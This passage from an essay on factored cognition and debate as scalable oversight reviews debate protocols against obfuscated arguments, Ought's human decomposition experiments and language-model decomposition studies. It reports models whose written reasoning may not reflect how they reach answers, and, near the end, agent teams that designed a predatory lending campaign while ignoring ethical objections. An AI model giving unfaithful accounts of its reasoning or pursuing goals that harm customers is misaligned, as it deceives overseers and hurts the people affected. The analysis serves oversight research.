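The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because a computation that is short when an AI system judges the steps can become far too long for the system to produce when people have to be able to judge them. The debaters could then unfold only part of the argument, which would make obfuscation possible again.

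Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which keeps the partial unfolding but no longer asks Bob to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim. Alice gains points if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points if she was wrong, and the points at stake grow each round.

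In the ten-level argument with one hidden flaw, Bob can give each of the first two subclaims a 1 in 2 chance of being false, each subclaim on the next level 1 in 4, and so on down to 1 in 1,024 for each final statement. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. If she always says that Bob is too pessimistic, she gains a tiny amount in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses almost a full point in the other, so her average gain is zero.

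The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true and requires all 100 of its subclaims to be true. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 1 per cent chance of being the false one. His position implies that her claim is certainly false, but each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so she has no large error to point to.

The stability condition excludes arguments like this by capping ρ, the factor by which errors in the parts can grow in the whole. For the claim that rests on a two-thirds majority of papers, ρ is 4, so Bob would have to be off by at least 25 percentage points on some part to be certain of the wrong conclusion. For a claim that needs all of its 100 parts, ρ is 100.

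An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion in her decomposition. Bob can stop a dishonest Alice without a stable argument or these answers, so on average the protocol doesn't reward false claims.

This guarantee holds only on average over a set of questions, and Bob has to adapt to whatever strategy Alice has settled on. The bound on his computing effort contains the factor 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims at each step. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for 99. An early version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

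In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Unless Bob can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive, he picks a part at random, with odds that he computes from the argument's structure, so he doesn't need to know which part is false. If Alice is lying, he has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false part at each level. For example, if every claim in a five-level argument rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 subclaims, there are about 9.5 billion final statements, but Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

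Li and colleagues also proved that if a protocol can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts, the checkers need on the order of ρᵈ verdicts for an argument d levels deep, counting a debater's predictions of verdicts. In the ten-level argument, both subclaims have to be true at every level, so ρ is 2 and the checkers need about 1,024 verdicts, as many as there are final statements. For arguments in which everything must be right, new debate rules of this kind can't do substantially better than checking everything. "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" suggests handling mathematical subclaims separately, with proofs that a computer can check, and keeping debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

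Similar conditions appear in work without a second debater. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, have a single AI system prove its answers to the judge. According to Li and colleagues, one of the paper's results requires a computation that still gives the right answer when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong, which is a special case of stability. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tested a protocol with a related robustness condition on images of handwritten digits. On the largest computations, the verifier did less work than computing the result directly would have taken. But the 50 images were chosen because they met the condition, and the computation was a majority vote that the verifier could have estimated by sampling, without help. The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but it is no evidence that hard questions are robust in this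 sense.

### Several conditional claims

The theorems replace the single hypothesis with several claims of the form "if the question can be decomposed in this way and the participants have these abilities, the scheme gives the right answer".

| Scheme | The decomposition must | The participants must |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Debate | end in statements the judge can verify | find any flaw that exists |
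| HCH without brute force | be one that people in the tree would find | answer the smallest questions and combine the answers |
| Doubly-efficient debate | be short enough to write out in full | predict how people would judge each step |
| Prover-estimator debate | be stable, with few parts at each step | answer every subquestion (the prover) and give good probabilities (the estimator) |
| The protocol of Li and colleagues | be stable | answer every subquestion (Alice) and sample parts correctly (Bob) |

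In every debate scheme discussed here, a machine proposes the decomposition, so none of the theorems show whether people could find one. Harth's alternating problem, that good questions depend on answers the person doesn't have yet, is therefore an objection to HCH but not to debate. Obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate even if every true answer has a perfect decomposition.

Christiano's forecast may still come true. If developers train a Questioner for amplification, both schemes will depend on machines to find the pieces, and both may work only on questions with short or stable arguments. Even then, researchers can't apply a result from one scheme to the other without checking which condition produced it. If a team of newcomers fails to find a proof, that is no evidence against debate. If a liar wins a debate by hiding an error, the true answer may still have a decomposition that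 any judge could check.

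## What experiments with people tested

From autumn 2018 until the end of 2019, Ought ran experiments with groups of people. At first the participants had to produce answers themselves, as the people in an HCH tree do. From March 2019 they judged answers that experts had given, which is closer to debate.

### Reading comprehension, ninety seconds at a time

Ought held seven one-hour online sessions on Mosaic, its web app for building trees of questions. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, and they generally had 90 seconds in each workspace.

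One person takes 5 to 10 minutes to answer such a question, while the groups needed at least one to two hours. If those hours are the total of everyone's work, splitting up the questions multiplied the effort by about twelve, and if they are elapsed time, the increase was far larger. The groups finished only a few of the questions they attempted. In the second session they had five to answer, so even ten people working without a pause would have had only two person-hours for each.

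Ought thought factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The group was confident that its participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. It also suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem.

Participants in these sessions had to find the subquestions themselves, so the sessions tested the search version, but only over a very short range. Every participant could presumably have answered the questions alone in ten minutes, about seven times as long as one workspace lasted. Nobody attempted a question that was too hard for every participant to answer alone.

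The twelvefold increase in time also combines two effects. Writing out one's reasoning as a tree takes time even for a person working alone, and isolation adds more because each new worker has to work out what a question means. In July 2018 Ought planned to separate these effects by comparing isolated workers with one person who fills in a whole tree, but the comparison it reported was with a person who simply reads the passage and answers.

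To save time, Ought added oracles to Mosaic. An oracle is a participant with full background knowledge and an unlimited budget who directly answers any subquestion that people could obviously break down further. The other participants can then spend their hour on the doubtful branches. This is sensible as long as the experimenters can tell which branches are doubtful. If an oracle answers a subquestion that isolated workers would have got wrong, the tree succeeds and the experimenters don't see the failure.

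### Programming in ten-minute turns

Relay, which Ought ran from September to November 2018, used a chain of people instead of a tree. Buck Shlegeris had the original idea. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require some mathematics and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to find how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and an editor for code. The next player, who had not seen the earlier work, took over both, and the chain continued until somebody had the right answer, which the website could confirm.

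By Ought's count at the end of 2018, 98 people had signed up and spent about 47 hours making 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, of which they solved four. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) gives slightly higher totals of 103 volunteers and 48 hours.

The players had very little time, which may help explain why they solved only four of the forty puzzles. Goldhaber and Evans thought that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 281 turns averaged seven per puzzle, or 70 minutes. A typical chain therefore had about as long as one person would have needed, with no extra time for reading other people's notes. Fifteen of the forty puzzles got four turns or fewer.

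The individual chains are more informative than the total. Three players in a row solved the puzzle Prize Strings, each building on the previous player's work. Thirteen attempts at another puzzle, A Scoop of Blancmange, ended with an answer that was off by 0.00000001. One player recalled opening some documents to find ten pages of earlier attempts and no clear next step. In a few cases, reading them took all ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task. For instance, one puzzle needed a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

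The longest chain, with 41 players and nearly seven hours of work, failed. The task was to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. The program recorded which digits a number had used, but one faulty line failed to mark the first digit. Nobody found the error, because a ten-minute turn was too short to understand both the puzzle and the code. A test on ten-digit numbers might have exposed it, since only 9,876,543,210 qualifies and a program that forgets the leading 9 would count none. Ought noted that such tests were helpful, as was spending part of a turn tidying up for the next player.

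Relay shows Harth's translation problem, the loss of whatever a person learns but doesn't write down. The loss is plainest in the ten-page documents, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from it. Some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, strangers introduced bugs, and there was no group of solo players for comparison. Goldhaber and Evans therefore concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person. In a later comment, the organiser said the experiment was not particularly informative about the larger question.

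One reader suggested having one in every few players only reorganise the notes. Players had already proposed something like this in at least one document, but Ought never tested it as a rule, and decided not to continue with Relay.

### From giving answers to judging them

In March 2019, Ought switched from what it called factored generation to factored evaluation. Participants had previously produced answers themselves, such as a list of all the nouns in a sentence, and now judged which of two proposed answers was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the switch. Checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one, and if an expert can already answer a question well, nobody needs to rebuild that ability from small pieces. When training an AI system, a judgement about which answer is better can serve directly as a reward, whereas a demonstration only shows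 one good answer.

The early experiments had also moved toward a contest between experts. Any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subquestions, so Ought had turned to oracles. When oracles answer most subquestions and an adversary picks the branches where decomposition might fail, the procedure is already close to such a contest.

In the new games, a judge had to decide, for example, what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read all of it gave different answers, one honest and one meant to deceive, and the judge could ask them up to six questions. The experts could lie about anything except the wording and position of quotations. When their replies to a question differed, a second judge chose between them in the same way, and so on until a judge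 decided without asking anything.

Trees of subquestions still grew too large. Six questions at the top, with six under each, already make 42. One tree in which judges asked 42 subquestions ran for more than two months, took 195 assignments from 22 participants, and never reached an answer. Ought then introduced Most Interesting Branch, a format close to debate in which the two experts agree on a single path to explore and concede the rest.

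Ought had hoped that participants would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but they mostly didn't. They found tricks that suited the rules and the album reviews but would not carry over to other questions, and Ought's staff also struggled to devise good strategies. This is some evidence for Harth's view that finding the right questions is the hard part. After the switch to evaluation, participants no longer had to find answers, but the judges still had to think of what to ask.

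Some of the strategies also gave that job to the experts. Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge always ask which procedure to use for deciding between the answers, and then follow it. Under another proposal, the experts would write out a complete argument in advance, in a standard format, for judges to check. By October 2019 Ought had not shown that any version worked reliably.

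### One step of an argument about a film

Ought's last experiment with people, described in "Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time" (2020), followed the idea of a complete argument. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with a few subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

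Participants then saw one step each, without the review or the rest of the argument. Some judged how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, and others judged how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

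For comparison, some participants saw only the claim, and others saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. Those who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. Ought then looked for the scoring rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80 per cent of accepted claims true.

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
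|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (2 of 2) | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of the full argument | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Calling every claim false would give the right answer about half the time. The 69 per cent result is modestly better than that, but Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data, and other rules gave much weaker results. For its closer analysis of errors, Ought used a rule under which a step passed if the judgement a quarter of the way up from the lowest was above 50 per cent. That rule accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so it got 28 of the 49 right, against 25 for calling everything false. The gap between 65 and 69 per cent is also far too small to show that subclaims helped. Detecting a difference that size reliably with separate sets of arguments would have required more than 2,000 arguments in each set.

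This experiment comes closest of Ought's to testing the existence version. An expert built the argument, as a debater would, and the judges only had to verify pieces of it. Many of the pieces were evidently too hard for the judges, in Harth's terms. The judges disagreed widely about the same step and on average rated most steps as likely to be true, even steps supporting claims that the experts had written to be false.

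One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Several passages in the review made clear that they were adults, one of them a college graduate, but no 200-character quotation was enough to show it. A short extract can be strong evidence for something that the whole text rules out. The rebutting expert knew this but could not explain it, because rebuttals could only be quotations. Ought suggested allowing experts to write rebuttals in their own words.

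The rejected true claims are more interesting for the hypothesis. In about half of them, the evidence was indirect. A review on Ebert's site might show that a film is good through a paragraph on the small humiliations its heroine suffers, without ever praising the film. The paragraph as a whole is plainly favourable, but no two lines from it would convince a stranger. Such a rejection could mean that the judgement resists decomposition, or that the question needed five levels and the tree had only two. Ought favoured the second explanation. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 rejections.

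Under this scoring, larger trees give judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. The average argument had 4.2 steps, and 42 per cent of the true claims were accepted, about what one would expect if judges passed each sound step 81 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps. At that rate, an argument with 20 sound steps would be accepted less than 2 per cent of the time. Deeper trees therefore help only if they make each step much easier to judge. Debate is less prone to this problem because its judge rules on only one step.

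Ought listed further weaknesses. The experts were its own employees and knew the experiment's purpose. They wrote each claim together with its argument, and were told to choose claims that suited a small tree. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument, though Ought excluded judgements from anyone who reported that this had influenced them.

### What Ought did next

The write-up ended with plans for deeper trees and for claims about whole collections of books, but Ought did not carry out these plans. It had finished its experiments on judging arguments at the end of 2019, and in 2020 it turned to software for forecasters.

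The disappointing results may have contributed to Ought's move from human participants to language models, but its 2019 report suggests another motive. Ought had used people mainly because machine learning systems could not yet reason about open-ended questions, and it meant to automate their work eventually. Language models soon became good enough to try. A LessWrong post in December 2020 invited readers to test a research assistant built on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year. The assistant, Elicit, became Ought's main product, which people use to search for academic papers and ask questions about them.

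Ought kept the underlying idea after the change. In an April 2022 essay, it argued for people supervising AI systems by their reasoning process instead of by results alone, and that year it published its tutorial on factored cognition with language models. It also used decomposition to judge the strength of findings from randomised controlled trials. Asked on a forum who else was still working on factored cognition, Stuhlmüller named Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI as people who wanted to work on it.

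Researchers at New York University later had people judge debates about a text they had not read. The judges did significantly better after hearing two opposed experts than after consulting a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. However, each judge followed the entire exchange, so the result suggests that an opponent helps but doesn't show whether isolated judges could have managed if each had seen only one step.

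### Wentworth's case against

In August 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, published "Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment" on the forum LessWrong. He warned readers that it was one-sided and that his considered opinions were kinder. He argued that Ought's results were predictable, because anyone who had worked for a few years at a company of more than a dozen people should have known that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive problems.

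He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that bureaucracies perform badly even though most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, because coordination and clean interfaces between one person's work and another's are scarce. For example, he expects a lawyer and a business owner who knows what she wants from a contract to write a worse one together than an owner who is also a legal expert would write alone. People have had centuries and a strong financial incentive to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution.

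Wentworth also had a participant's account of Relay, in which the notes were mostly useless, people spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work, and eventually somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. This matches part of what Goldhaber and Evans reported, though Prize Strings went the other way. The account is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it seems, because if one player could solve a puzzle in a single turn, the puzzle did not test whether a group can do what its members can't.

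Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about decomposition, replied that he had predicted the result too. Before anyone had played, he wrote that one of the puzzles seemed nearly impossible in ten-minute turns. He expected it to take more than 250 hours, or 1,500 players, which is five times the work that Relay later spent on all forty puzzles. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was more feasible, and guessed that the fifth player might solve it while ignoring the first four. Since an optimist and a pessimist both expected the result, it should not have changed either one's view much.

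Shah and Wentworth disagreed about how far lessons from human organisations carry over. Shah pointed out that a tree of AI systems reuses one model, so developers have to work out a good protocol only once, whereas a company has to train every employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the scheme depends on better protocols, proposals should describe them in more detail and somebody should be testing them on people now. He gave less weight to Shah's point about the enormous size of the tree, because real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

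Another participant in the discussion, Wei Dai, argued that economists explain most of the waste in organisations by people's conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. Someone else described a shared house whose residents all trusted one another. During the pandemic they spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of infection risk that a person brought home. The charge helped by letting people see how much their choices burdened the others, not by stopping anyone from cheating. Wei Dai agreed that such information takes a lot of work to gather, but asked why that should matter in a tree with unlimited free labour.

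Earlier in the discussion, Wentworth had given Wei Dai an example of how size alone could hurt a tree. In a huge tree, a few helpers will ignore their question and send back something like an urgent warning for the person at the top. Each person above chooses which messages to pass on, so the most persuasive ones get furthest, whether or not they are true. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when every copy is honest. The argument resembles Vaniver's worry about nonsense spreading through a tree.

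The most direct objection was that companies obviously get more done than individuals. Wentworth replied that a hundred people achieve more in a month because they put in a hundred times the hours. The hypothesis requires that they succeed when nobody does more than a small part. An engineer who sided with him had often seen ten people design something better than any of them could alone, but only because they constantly explained things to one another and ended up with largely the same understanding. The engineer wrote that the project would collapse if they were replaced with a hundred people who each had a tenth of the time.

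This is the best evidence in the exchange, because it concerns skilled teams with months to practise, which Ought never had. It counts against the search version for people but is only weak evidence about the existence version, since a design that ten engineers couldn't have split up in advance may still be easy to check in pieces once they have finished it. Wentworth was much more optimistic about factoring mathematics than real-world problems, and he accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets factor some problems well. His objection was that aligning AI requires a great many subproblems all to factor, so one exception could ruin the result. Relay's puzzles were mathematical, so if mathematics is the favourable case, its poor results are probably due more to its short chains and mixed players than to decomposition in general.

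### What failure would have looked like

Ought defined success in its judging games as the judge consistently picking the honest answer, even against a very strong deceiver. It never specified a result that would count as failure. That is normal for exploratory work and fits the view of factored cognition as a research programme, but it lets supporters and critics each interpret the same results in their own favour.

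Relay shows how far the experiments were from a fair test of the hypothesis. If passing work along takes twelve times as long as working alone, as the SAT questions suggested, a 45-minute puzzle needs nine hours, or 54 ten-minute turns. The longest chain had only 41, so every chain would have run out of turns on a puzzle of that length, even if the method worked as well as it had on Mosaic.

A test that the search version could fail would use players who have each solved similar puzzles alone, so that failure couldn't be blamed on lack of skill. They would practise together first. The experimenters would fix the time limit, message length and total working time beforehand. The total would have to be generous, perhaps fifty times what one person needs. For a 45-minute puzzle that is 37.5 hours, which is most of the total labour in Relay, and twenty puzzles would take 750 hours. If the group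 still solved hardly any, the search version would be false for those people under those limits, and a supporter would have to say which limit to relax and how that should change the result.

Solving the hardest exercise in a textbook, as in Harth's forecast, would be harder than this because the participants would also be new to the subject. A group that can't solve puzzles its own members find manageable is unlikely to solve such an exercise, so the puzzle test, which takes fewer resources, should come first.

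## What experiments with language models tested

Language models make some of these experiments much easier to run. Experimenters don't have to recruit volunteers, and because a model keeps no memory between calls, they can decide exactly what each worker sees. A single call also closely matches the worker in Ought's formal description. But models change quickly, so a result from 2023 mostly describes a model that is no longer in use.

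### Early tests, now history

EleutherAI tested GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic, on nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. The prompt contained ten solved examples, which either gave only the answers or showed each expression being simplified one operation at a time. A second task used functions that call other functions, so finding one value of h meant first finding two values of g, each of which needed two values of f. Separate calls to the model listed the values needed and later combined them.

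| Task | Depth | Correct with splitting | Correct without splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested expressions | 1 | 66% | 15% |
| | 2 | 39% | 4% |
| | 3 | 17% | 2% |
| Functions of functions | 1 | 22% | 3% |
| | 2 | 6% | 0.6% |
| | 3 | 0.9% | 0% |

Splitting problems into subquestions at least quadrupled GPT-3's success rate wherever it got anything right without splitting. But accuracy still fell sharply with depth, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. The sample prompts for the functions contain mistakes. One gives 5 as the value of f(5) but then calculates with 44. If the real prompts had the same fault, they taught GPT-3 to ignore the answers to its subquestions, and the scores in the lower half of the table may be too low.

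The method failed on word problems. GPT-3 scored between 21 and 22.5 per cent whether or not its examples included worked solutions, and guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent. EleutherAI suspected that going from the story to the right calculation was too large a step. The rules of arithmetic determine how to break a calculation into steps, but in a word problem the model has to work that out itself.

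*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into subquestions makes a model's written reasoning a more accurate account of how the model reaches its answer. Developers would like to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, but a model can write down one line of reasoning and reach its answer by another.

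*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* compared several ways of getting a model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In a *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in one call. In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, it writes subquestions and answers them, also in one call. In *factored decomposition*, it writes subquestions, and a separate call answers each one, given only that subquestion. The model then revises the list, filling in the answers it has received, until it has enough to answer the original question.

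| Measure | Solved examples only | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.7 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to planted mistakes | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy when the question contains a misleading hint | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

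For the two sensitivity measures, the researchers cut off part of the reasoning or inserted a mistake into it, then checked how much the final answer changed. A higher score means the model relied more on its written reasoning. For the last measure, they added something misleading to the question, such as a user's suggested answer, and measured how many percentage points accuracy fell.

The two decomposition columns separate the effect of writing reasoning as questions and answers from the effect of isolating the calls that answer them. The question-and-answer format alone tripled the model's sensitivity to planted mistakes, but it did worse than a plain chain of thought at resisting misleading hints. Only isolation helped with hints, because a call that never sees the user's suggestion can't be swayed by it. So for supervision, a worker's ignorance of the larger question can be an advantage.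 Accuracy with isolation was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought. The measures show that the model used its written steps, but not that the steps contain everything that influenced it.

### A million steps without an error

EleutherAI's falling scores reflect the general problem that small error rates compound. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, addressed this problem using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Twenty discs take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. A worker who gets 999 moves in 1,000 right has about a 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ chance of getting them all right.

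In one experiment, separate model calls voted on each move until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each call is independently right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong calls give the same answer. Flipping every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer k ahead produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The flipped sequence has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so the original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely. Since this holds for every such sequence, the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

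With p at 0.999 and a lead of three, the odds of a correct move are 999³ to 1, or nearly a billion to one. A million moves then include about 0.001 wrong ones on average.

| Required lead | Chance of a perfect run, 1 error in 1,000 | Chance of a perfect run, 1 error in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2 | 35% | practically zero |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

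At an error rate of one in a thousand, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds that the leading answer is correct by 999, so a puzzle a thousand times longer needs a lead of only one more vote. The method depends on splitting the puzzle into small pieces. If each call made 10,000 moves, two correct calls would have to agree on all 10,000, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the whole puzzle would cost more than ten thousand times as much to solve.

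In the real run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, solved the puzzle without a mistake. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy, and returned the next move and the new position. The lead was three, so the run took at least three million calls. The system discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), because replies past about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten.

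The calculation assumes that errors are independent. When the team had the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got no step wrong both times, which is encouraging. But one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, so some positions are harder for the model than others. Voting corrects occasional slips, but it can't correct a misunderstanding that most calls share. If only 40 per cent of calls on a step are right and the rest agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that chance.

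People also did all the decomposing. Meyerson and colleagues took the step size as given and put the strategy in every prompt, to test execution separately from insight. Ought already knew that a tree could run any program if nobody made mistakes, and this experiment showed that workers who make mistakes can run a program too.

The puzzle also suits isolated workers unusually well. A position of twenty discs fits into a short message and contains everything the next worker needs, unlike the notes in Relay.

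### Models that choose the pieces

In other work, the model does the splitting. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a method in which a model lists subproblems and marks which of them depend on others. The model solves a dependent subproblem, or splits it further, only after it has the earlier answers. The method uses the same general examples of splitting for every kind of task. Handling dependencies this way partly answers Harth's objection that good questions come out of earlier answers. But the model still has to foresee at the start that a subproblem will be needed, and Harth was worried about questions that nobody could have foreseen.

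*Recursive Language Models* (2025) deals with texts that are too long for a model to read reliably in one go. The text is stored as a variable in a programming session rather than given to the model directly, and the model writes code to search it, split it and call further models on the pieces. This is close to Ought's idea of pointers, because in both a worker can handle a document without opening it.

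Much of the benefit comes from the programming session rather than the sub-calls. Even without sub-calls, a model could work on inputs far beyond its normal limit, and it beat other general methods on most of the long-text tests. Sub-calls improved results when the answer depended on almost every line. For example, to count the complaints among 10,000 customer messages, a model can use a sub-call to classify each message, while a program alone can only search for telltale words. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5 mini working recursively beat the larger GPT-5 working normally on difficult long-text tests, and cost less per question.

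Of the results here, this one looks most like amplification, because weaker workers with little context outperformed a stronger one with all of it. But the task was easy to divide, since a long document can be cut almost anywhere and the question for each part is nearly the same.

Problems made of interdependent subproblems are a harder test. On a benchmark of such problems, the recursive model reliably mapped out each problem and solved it part by part when the researchers gave it explicit hints about how to decompose the task, so part of the decomposition still came from people.

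More levels don't necessarily help either. The original experiments stopped at one level of helpers by default. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated them with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and allowed deeper recursion. The models made redundant calls, took far longer, used huge amounts of text and stopped producing answers in the right format. These results are a warning for HCH, which has unlimited depth, but they come from models that were prompted to recurse, not trained to.

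*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) is about training a model to work on a stack of frames, which are separate stretches of text, one for each open subproblem. The model reads only the frame it is working in. When it finishes a subproblem, only the answer goes back to the frame above, which is how a reply works in Ought's workspace. The main claim is that models that work this way generalise to domains outside their training.

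### When a team beats one agent

An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing its own actions and using tools such as a code editor. Many developers now run agents in teams, and comparing these teams with single agents comes closest to testing decomposition on ordinary work.

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarises a Google study of 180 arrangements of agents. Teams did much better than a single agent on tasks whose parts can be done in parallel, and worse on tasks where each step depends on the last. Unblocked, a software company, reports the improvement as 81 per cent and the loss as up to 70 per cent. A model built from the results identified the best arrangement for 87 per cent of tasks not used to build it.

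That pattern fits Harth's view that splitting fails where thinking has to alternate between questions and answers. But dependence between steps can't be the whole obstacle, because a chain of isolated calls solved the Towers of Hanoi, a strictly sequential task. How much the next worker has to know seems to matter more, and in most sequential work the next worker has to know a lot.

@IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？* describes tests in which the AI company Cohere compared a single agent with a team on 200 tasks. Each task was to rebuild a program that the agents could run but not read. In the team, a lead agent handed out subtasks, and each worker saw only its own subtask and reported back, although all of them shared the same files. A single agent running the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 52.1 per cent of the hidden tests on average, and a team passed 61.8 per cent.

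When Cohere told the agents to plan first, then write the code, then check it, the single agent's score rose to 57.7 per cent and the team's to 63.1, closing almost half the gap between them. Teams also cost four to seven times as much.

Most of the remaining benefit came from investigation. A lead that used workers only to explore the program and plan, and then wrote all the code itself, scored 63.6 per cent for $249, against 63.2 per cent for $510 when workers helped at every stage. Adding explorers kept helping up to sixteen, the most Cohere tried. Using more than four workers to write code lowered the score slightly, because each got a smaller fragment of the plan. This is roughly what Harth's account of subproblems predicts, since an explorer's findings are short but the knowledge needed to write a piece of a program is not.

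In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), a single agent with a library of written skills came close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens, until the library held too many skills that were easy to confuse. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues that anyone who proposes a team of agents to serve users must justify it, because earlier studies had left users out.

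Other researchers have found failures similar to those Wentworth complained about in bureaucracies. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes an Emory and Stanford study in which teams of agents performed worse than their most capable member, even when the researchers told the agents who that was. The agents tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

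The same article describes a study that matters more for safety, in which researchers from Anthropic and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, gave twelve simulated tasks to single agents and to teams with specialised roles. On every task, the team did better on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one task, a bank wanted higher margins on new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it identified this as predatory lending, and it scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The team designed a campaign aimed at customers in low-income areas and scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

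The researchers blamed the division of labour. Agents that searched for information or projected revenue did their own part and never considered the whole plan, and agents who raised ethical concerns got no reply or dropped out of later conversations. This weakens the case for trusting iterated amplification, because a person might have endorsed nearly every step even though the combined result was at fault. In an amplification tree, the person who combines the answers is supposed to notice such a problem, but she can do so only if the answers mention it. The gap was much smaller with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4, so splitting work doesn't always produce a gap of the same size.

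Conflicting interests are a separate problem. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated user an agent and made the agents share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, one agent serving everyone did better than separate agents. Wei Dai argued that copies of one person would not have such conflicts, so this result has little bearing on HCH. The studies from Emory and Stanford and from MATS are more relevant because their agents shared a goal.

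### Shared files

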